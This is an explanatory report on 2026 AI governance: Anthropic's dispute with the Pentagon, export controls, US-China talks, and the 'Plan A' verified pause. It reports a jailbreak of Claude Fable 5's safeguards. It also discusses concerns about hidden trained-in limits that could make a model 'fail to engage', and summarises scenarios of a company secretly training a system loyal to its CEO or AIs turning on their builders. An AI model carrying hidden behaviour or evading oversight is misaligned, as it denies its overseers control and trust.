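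## Anthropic and the US government in 2026

A company can also act as an outside check on a state. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes, and the Pentagon tried to shut it out of all defence work. Anthropic's limits were a negotiated check, because the Pentagon had agreed to them and was in a position to refuse them later. In June the government imposed a check on Anthropic, issuing an order that led the company to switch off its two newest models for almost three weeks.

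### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or alter a model or shut it down once the military had it, so the limits depended on the Pentagon complying with them.

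In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

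The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government should decide how the military uses its tools. It also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. The Pentagon also objected when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation. According to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

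### The ultimatum

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

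Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The day after the designations were dated, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

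OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

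### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because they were made under different laws, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. It went to a district court in California to challenge the designation under a Pentagon procurement law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

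| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation and wider bans unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
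| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier | Remove Claude and bar it from contractors' Pentagon work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The two limits were already in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government said it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press, but Lin ruled that it could not punish the company for those statements.

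The government's case had also changed. According to an Anthropic filing described in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the government first claimed that Anthropic had a veto over Claude after delivery. It then dropped this claim and said its real concern was that Anthropic might hide limits in future models that the Pentagon's tests would miss.

The appeals court accepted that second concern. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract limits by training them into Claude, so a defence system might "fail to engage". The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's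 demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She did not believe Congress had intended this.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the two laws define the risk differently (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The threat to compel Anthropic's help and the message about being close to a deal fit Lin's account better, since neither makes much sense if officials expected sabotage.

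On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

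Even a complete victory in court would not make the military accept Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying it. The courts can still protect the company's other business.

### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers.

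On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department issued the order under export control law, under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic said the government had cited national security authorities, but its statement did not name a statute. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

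Anthropic switched off both models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software risked an interruption even if all their staff were American.

According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in finding software flaws. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July without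 ever explaining them. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but the government gave the public little reason to think it was serious.

The order, as Anthropic quoted it, made no exception for allies. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, yet the ban applied equally to British and Chinese officials. Foreign governments and companies now have a reason to keep a second supplier or to use open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off. Several of the best open-weight models come from China, the country that worries Washington most, so issuing such orders often could send customers there.

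The suspension also set the company back in a close race, because it lasted nearly three weeks, a large part of the time a model usually stays in first place.

### What gives a supplier leverage

A supplier's power to set terms depends on how much worse the next-best model is and how long it will stay worse. For example, a military might value a leading model at 100 a month without limits on its use and 95 with them. A rival's model has no limits but is worth only 90 a month until the rival catches up, and 100 after that. If the military plans two years ahead, accepting the limits is worth 24 × 95 = 2,280 to it.

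| Rival catches up in | Value of switching | Best choice if switching is free | Best choice if switching costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2,370 | Switch | Switch |
| 9 months | 2,310 | Switch | Accept the limits |
| 18 months | 2,220 | Accept the limits | Accept the limits |

Anthropic was in a weak position by this measure, because the leading American companies were only a few months apart. The Pentagon could expect to find a model as good as Claude well before the six-month phase-out ended. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during those months, which spared the military most of the disruption. He may have valued freedom from limits more than this example assumes, since conceding to one supplier would have encouraged others to ask for the same.

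The suppliers would have had far more leverage if they had acted together. If OpenAI and the others had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had no comparable American model to switch to. Instead, each company that accepted "all lawful uses" left the rest with more to lose by refusing.

Better models did help Anthropic elsewhere in government. In April it briefed officials on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it less than two months after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Lin's first ruling had suspended that ban, but officials did not have to use the model. Their interest brought Anthropic government work but did not get the Pentagon to accept its two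 limits.

The state has leverage over AI companies even without good AI of its own, because it is a large customer, writes the export rules, and can threaten to compel a company to work for it. Courts can slow the state down, as Lin did for most of the year, but a company has to obey a government order while contesting it.

### Could a company outgrow its government?

A much larger lead could change this. An essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence argues that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do most AI research. The first company to reach that point would progress much faster than its rivals until they reached it too.

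At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a three-month lead is worth 3.5 points. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, the leader gains 35 points in those three months, before its rival's research speeds up too. That is two and a half years of progress at the old rate. If research only doubles in speed, the leader gains 7 points, slightly less than the gap between the best American and Chinese models in the spring. The argument therefore depends on a very large acceleration, and nobody knows whether one is possible.

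According to the essay, police forces and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's system were far better than all the others, the government would have to rely on it even for protection against that company. The company could secretly train the system to be loyal to its chief executive. It could also keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

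An obvious reply is that software runs on machines the state can physically reach. A data centre has a known address and uses as much electricity as a town, and the government can cut off its power. The company also relies on the state for protection against foreign spies and saboteurs. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its best models in response to a single government order, so the government could still control a leading company at that time.

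Other forms of dependence would help less in a fast takeover. A company needs a steady supply of new chips, which the state can block, but the chips already installed would keep running for years. Staff can refuse to take part, warn officials or face arrest, but they matter less as AI takes over their work, which is a premise of the argument.

All these replies also assume that officials notice the danger in time and are willing to act. They may not notice if the company keeps its best model internal. And if the military's defences run on the company's AI, cutting the power would disable those defences. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude even though good substitutes were available. Removing a system with no substitute would be much harder, so the government might lose control by becoming dependent on a company long before that company could defeat it by force.

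One remedy is to keep several companies equally capable, but the essay notes that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. It recommends two rules instead, both of which outsiders would need to verify. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The June order had the opposite effect, since it took the models away from customers without barring Anthropic's American staff from using them.

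The second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. That would guard against a disloyal system, but it would not have settled the dispute with the Pentagon, because Anthropic objected partly to surveillance that the law might already allow.

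## The United States and China: chip controls and talks without limits

The export control law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026 is also Washington's main way to hold back Chinese AI developers. Since 2022 the department has used it to restrict the chips they can buy. These controls are an imposed check because they limit Chinese developers whether or not China agrees. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and warn each other of incidents, but neither accepted a limit on its own AI work.

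### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* traces the policy to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

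The first rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for China. A year later officials dropped the data-exchange test. They also limited performance density to stop buyers from getting round the rule with a larger number of small chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*. Officials would normally deny applications to sell restricted chips to China.

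President Trump later allowed some sales. In December 2025 the chipmaker AMD had licences to ship some of its MI308 chips to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15 percent, while Nvidia still could not sell its H200 there (Pakistan Today, *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative*, 2025). By November 2026 the H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence.

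Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, but on 16 November 2026 it released a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if the operator starts serving such customers. The rule also covers data centres that train models for Chinese companies, and existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant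 Computing Power* (2026).

This is a low threshold. At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run at which California's safety law begins to apply.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. China threatened countermeasures and has some means of carrying them out. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

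### Whether the controls widen the gap

It is unclear how much the controls have added to the American lead. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers the period since 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it does not show how large the gap was before them. The controls may have stopped China from catching up, or they may have made little difference because China found other ways to keep pace.

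Chip controls could matter more for how long China would take to catch up than for the size of the US lead. In Gan's model, a follower with less computing power takes much longer to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The United States could therefore gain considerable room to slow down by keeping China short of chips, even if the US lead in published scores never changed.

Ahmed forecasts that the lead could grow to nine months, but the forecast depends on both the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lead does grow, it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

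China's most ambitious way of catching up is to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own suppliers. He described those suppliers as "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but he was defending American policy and gave no measurements. If the orders really are so few, China seems to be accepting less computing power now to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off later. The controls could then widen the gap for some years before becoming less effective.

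Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is faster. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of systematically distilling American models, and Beijing calls the accusation groundless, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. A follower that learns this way avoids many of the leader's failed experiments, so it needs fewer chips. But it learns mostly what the leader's products can already do, so distillation is better for staying close than for overtaking. An American company can make distillation harder by restricting access to its models, but it would lose some customers.

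Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business soon offered it to their customers. Publishing the weights lets a Chinese company reach users abroad without supplying the chips that run the model. It also puts pressure on the prices American companies charge, which help pay for their research.

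### The September agreement

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, prepared the agreement in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, so the two sides discussed the dangers of AI but not the main American measure against Chinese AI.

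Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House four days later, and each government published its own account. According to the White House's fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), refers to an "AI dialogue" and does not mention a change of name. The White House expected the next exchange "by November", while China expected it in November. The accounts otherwise match. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a planned channel for reporting incidents.

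Neither defines an incident or says what a government must report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call. The researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines American AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese systems by accident, and sees no clear way for Washington to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Sharing the agents' records might convince China, but it could also reveal how the American company trains and guards its models.

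A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their long-range missiles.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent expanded the aims of the dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could make both countries' models safer, but it would not let either country test the other's models.

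Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented chips was due to take effect. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting did not mention the chip controls.

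The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI launch major military operations by itself. This is the closest the two countries have come to a limit. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The word "major" is also open to interpretation, and an officer who approved every recommendation from a machine would arguably comply. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that under the pressure of war, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

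The incident channel had made little visible progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" a way for the two countries to notify each other, and says its scope and operation are unclear. That wording is weaker than September's. It is also unclear whether officials held the round of dialogue promised for November.

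The two governments have set no limits on computing power or on what their models can do. Neither has agreed to admit the other's inspectors, and they have no agreed penalty for concealing an incident. At most, each can expect the other to use the channel to disclose what it chooses.

### Why neither government will slow down

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was far ahead and meant to stay there. He also ruled out sharing much with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the lead at a year or more, which is longer than most estimates. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, raised a different objection, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree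 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

American technology leaders have called for pacing AI development, and China's foreign ministry dismissed those calls as "fear-mongering". Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. A country in second place has more to gain from sharing than from a slowdown that keeps it second, though Chinese officials did not give that as their reason.

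Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump's remarks fit both judgements, since he agreed to talks and gave the American lead as his reason for not going beyond them.

### Monitoring for early warning

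*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the two countries might accept monitoring without accepting limits. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing power. Data centres would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for a visit if they did not match. Both countries could keep building stronger models, which a verified pause would not allow, but each would have more time to respond to the other's advances.

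The bargain is most plausible when neither country can be sure of a lasting lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of them will make the next breakthrough. If it comes as a surprise, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 30 by having to respond in haste. Monitoring would give enough warning to prevent both outcomes, but each side would lose 1 through leaked secrets. A leader with a 60 percent chance of making the breakthrough would accept monitoring, because its expected result without it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, which is worse than −1. With an 80 percent chance, its expected result without monitoring is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so it would refuse. The follower would accept in either case. But if a surprise gave the winner a lasting advantage worth 50 instead of 10, even a leader with a 60 percent chance would refuse, because its expected result without monitoring would be 18.

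Leaked secrets may do much more harm than in this example. Daley warns that even summary records could reveal how often a company runs experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Better analysis increases this risk, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at inferring other things from the same data. The inspected country then offers less data, so the other country has more doubts and asks for more access. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side confirm exactly what the monitors learned, but concedes that nobody has shown such systems would work against a hostile state.

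Computing power may also become a poorer guide to capability. Developers are learning to train good models with less of it, and a model can gain abilities by computing for longer when someone uses it. Monitors would also have to detect an undeclared training run before it ended, because once the developer has trained and copied the model, the other country has lost much of its time to respond.

Joint trials could provide evidence for this view if monitors found hidden training runs in time and learned little else. Daley proposes starting the trials before treaty talks, as scientists did with their two decades of tests on ways to detect nuclear explosions. A clearer American position would also help, because Bessent has called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers, while Trump has said he does not want to open up.

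### The cheating objection

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make the opposite case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They give two reasons why Beijing would want AI arms control. The first is that it intends to cheat. They argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. The second is that China knows it is behind in leading models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

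As the follower, China would gain from a limit that bound only the United States. But if Beijing were eager for such a limit, its foreign ministry would have had little reason to dismiss the American calls for a slower pace. American law is also a weaker guarantee than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, since it did not keep the United States in the Iran deal.

Their first reason depends on whether inspectors could catch a cheat, which Dodge and Hochberg think is almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. (They say that Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from a conversation with one of them.) The argument is strong against limits on how people use a model but weaker against limits on training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

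The Soviet record supports them only in part. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that had no inspectors, but it destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which had many. That is a reason to distrust promises nobody can check, including the reported understanding on military AI.

The objection that China would cheat would be stronger if China concealed a serious incident once the channel was working, or called for limits while refusing inspections that the United States was willing to accept. China could weaken the objection by keeping to a small agreement that outsiders could check.

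### Bargaining from a wider lead

Others want the United States to extend its lead before it bargains. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan set the goal of a larger lead but did not mention a later bargain. Amodei wants a longer lead partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. A country far ahead could offer chips or access in return for limits, and could give up some of its lead and still be ahead.

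Supporters can point to 1963, when the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and still agreed to ban nuclear tests above ground. But the ban needed no inspectors and left both countries free to build more weapons. In 1970, when the United States was ahead in putting multiple warheads on a missile, it proposed terms that would have kept the Soviet Union behind, and got no agreement. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, the leader no longer wants a bargain once the gap is wide enough.

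In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control, without waiting for a wider US lead. He compares the present race with the nuclear competition of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the superpowers came close to war over Cuba before they began to limit their weapons. Widening the lead by restricting China's access to chips would take years, and an accident could happen first.

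The best evidence for widening the American lead before negotiating limits would be an American offer to ease the chip controls in return for limits that both sides could verify. But in September, American officials kept the controls out of the AI talks. Trump already believed the United States was at least a year ahead, and he treated that lead as a reason not to open up.

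## Plan A: a proposed verified pause between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. That July Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (2026), a detailed proposal for limits that each country could check. *AI 2040* calls the proposal Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. In November Gan published a mathematical model of how long such a pause could hold.

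### The timetable

In the story, an American president offers China a deal in 2029, after an election dominated by AI.

| Period | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| From 2029 | Declare their computing sites and temporarily stop training new models |
| Early 2030s | Resume training in inspected data centres, under a capability ceiling that both raise together |
| 2035 to 2040 | Pause at the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make stronger ones safe |
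| 2040 | Resume, if they are confident that they can trust the AIs |

Life would change quickly even on this slower path. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and that a "citizens' dividend" paid for by AI supports people who have lost theirs.

Plan A proposes a temporary pause, on the expectation that any deal will eventually break down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, notes that START and New START lasted only a few decades. Cheating would also get easier over time. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them, but as chips and training methods improve, a laboratory small enough to hide might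 one day be able to train a dangerous model. The two countries should therefore solve the safety problem while the pause lasts.

### Open research and reversible progress

Each country would regulate its own AI companies, but under "total research transparency" those companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. They would keep the models' weights secret, because if the weights were published, a hidden project could use them and anyone could remove the models' safeguards.

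A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. The work is public, so researchers everywhere notice at once. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators are alarmed because a safety test means little if the model can gain new abilities afterwards. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after an argument both leaders ban the method.

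Open research could also spread dangerous ideas. On a forum where the AI Futures Project had announced the plan, one reader wanted to restrict publication in case someone found a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

The plan also tries to make progress reversible. Both countries would keep building data centres during the deal, so if it collapsed they would race with far more computing power than before. To prevent this, each would put its new data centres where the other could easily destroy or seize them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes China building in Canada and the United States building in Mongolia. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other. The AI Futures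 Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Plan A deliberately leaves each side open to attack, whereas most arms control tries to stop inspectors from learning where to strike.

Each country would also keep as much computing power in storage as it had before the deal, safe from destruction. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's working computing power and 80 percent of what was in storage, while China would have 20 percent and 8 percent. If the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed the new data centres, the American advantage would jump from less than 2:1 to 10:1. That might reassure the United States before it signed, but it would also mean the country had less to lose by breaking the deal later.

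### Why the leader would sign

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a leading power restrained itself to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and could do so again. He argues that it has more reason to do so with AI, because nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them. He thinks that, under current conditions, advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A president might also be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which isn't possible with nuclear weapons. If he is right, the leading power would benefit from a slower pace even if its rival were certain to stay behind.

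The follower has a simpler reason to agree, because in the scenario China is behind in both models and computing power, and an enforced tie is better than what it expects from a race. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing would see it that way. China leads in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and a confident rising power may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will ruin it. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, or failed to see the danger, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more. The author added that, in general, the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

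The American decision is therefore the weak point, and the scenario doesn't try to predict it. It assumes that the United States chooses wisely, while other countries act as they realistically would. Its authors expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that a president could not carry it out alone, because Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and private companies own the laboratories and data centres. The scenario's authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

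Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects slower American development to slow China too, since much of China's progress builds on American work. This approach would suit a leading state that is willing to slow down but does not yet trust its rival.

### Disputes and surveillance

*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. The plan describes in detail how each country could cripple the other's economy, but before that point the two countries would only bargain and threaten, as the president and Xi do in the 2031 example. Governments usually sign agreements to reduce what they have to fight over. The plan's author answered that transparency and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the current situation, and invited better ideas. That may be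 true, but a government deciding whether to expose its economy to a rival would probably want to know the rules first.

A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also trigger the destruction of data centres to gain an economic advantage. Each side would find it harder to tell a real alarm from an excuse than it would with a missile launch, because radar can detect a launch but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a training run was dangerous.

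Other critics fear surveillance, because inspectors would read data passing through the machines that run AI models, and in the scenario almost all work depends on those machines. The plan would allow companies not to record customers' requests, but would guarantee this only for a small share of the world's computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips costing around $40,000 each, not phones and laptops. However, inspectors could read requests that a phone sends to a monitored data centre. The plan's author said it would still work if a much larger share of computing power were private.

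### More chips, faster collapse

Forethought objects that computing power would build up during the deal, making an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a runaway pace, much faster if the deal broke down. By its reading of the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

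The deal would then depend on both governments being willing and able to destroy the data centres in time. Suppose China catches the United States cheating. It can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. If it destroyed them, China would lose most of its AI economy, and might still not win if the Americans had already copied their new model elsewhere. Forethought points out that this reverses nuclear deterrence, where fear of retaliation keeps each side from striking. In Plan A, the same fear would keep a country from carrying out the punishment on which the deal rests. The punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding.

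The AI Futures Project knew of the problem and proposes destroying compute as the answer. One of its members, Thomas Larsen, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if inspection and destruction both work reliably and hidden projects are a serious threat. Forethought leans towards starting instead by freezing chip production and improving software slowly. Governments could add computing power later if that proved safer, but scrapping factories they had already built would be much harder. The drawbacks are that better software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does, and that bigger models may be easier to keep safe than cleverer ones.

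### A stricter draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, has proposed a longer halt in a draft by its staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

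Plan A and MIRI's proposal both rely on verification because neither country trusts the other. MIRI would restrict dangerous research, while Plan A would publish most of it and decide afterwards what to ban. MIRI's version leaves less potential for a sudden jump in capabilities if the pause ends, but it has to last longer, and the AI Futures Project fears that a full shutdown would collapse within a decade or so. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people working with AIs on safety would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead, but that trying the plan might produce evidence that convinces leaders to shut everything down.

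### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could already do much to find and count AI chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. For older chips, they could start with the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

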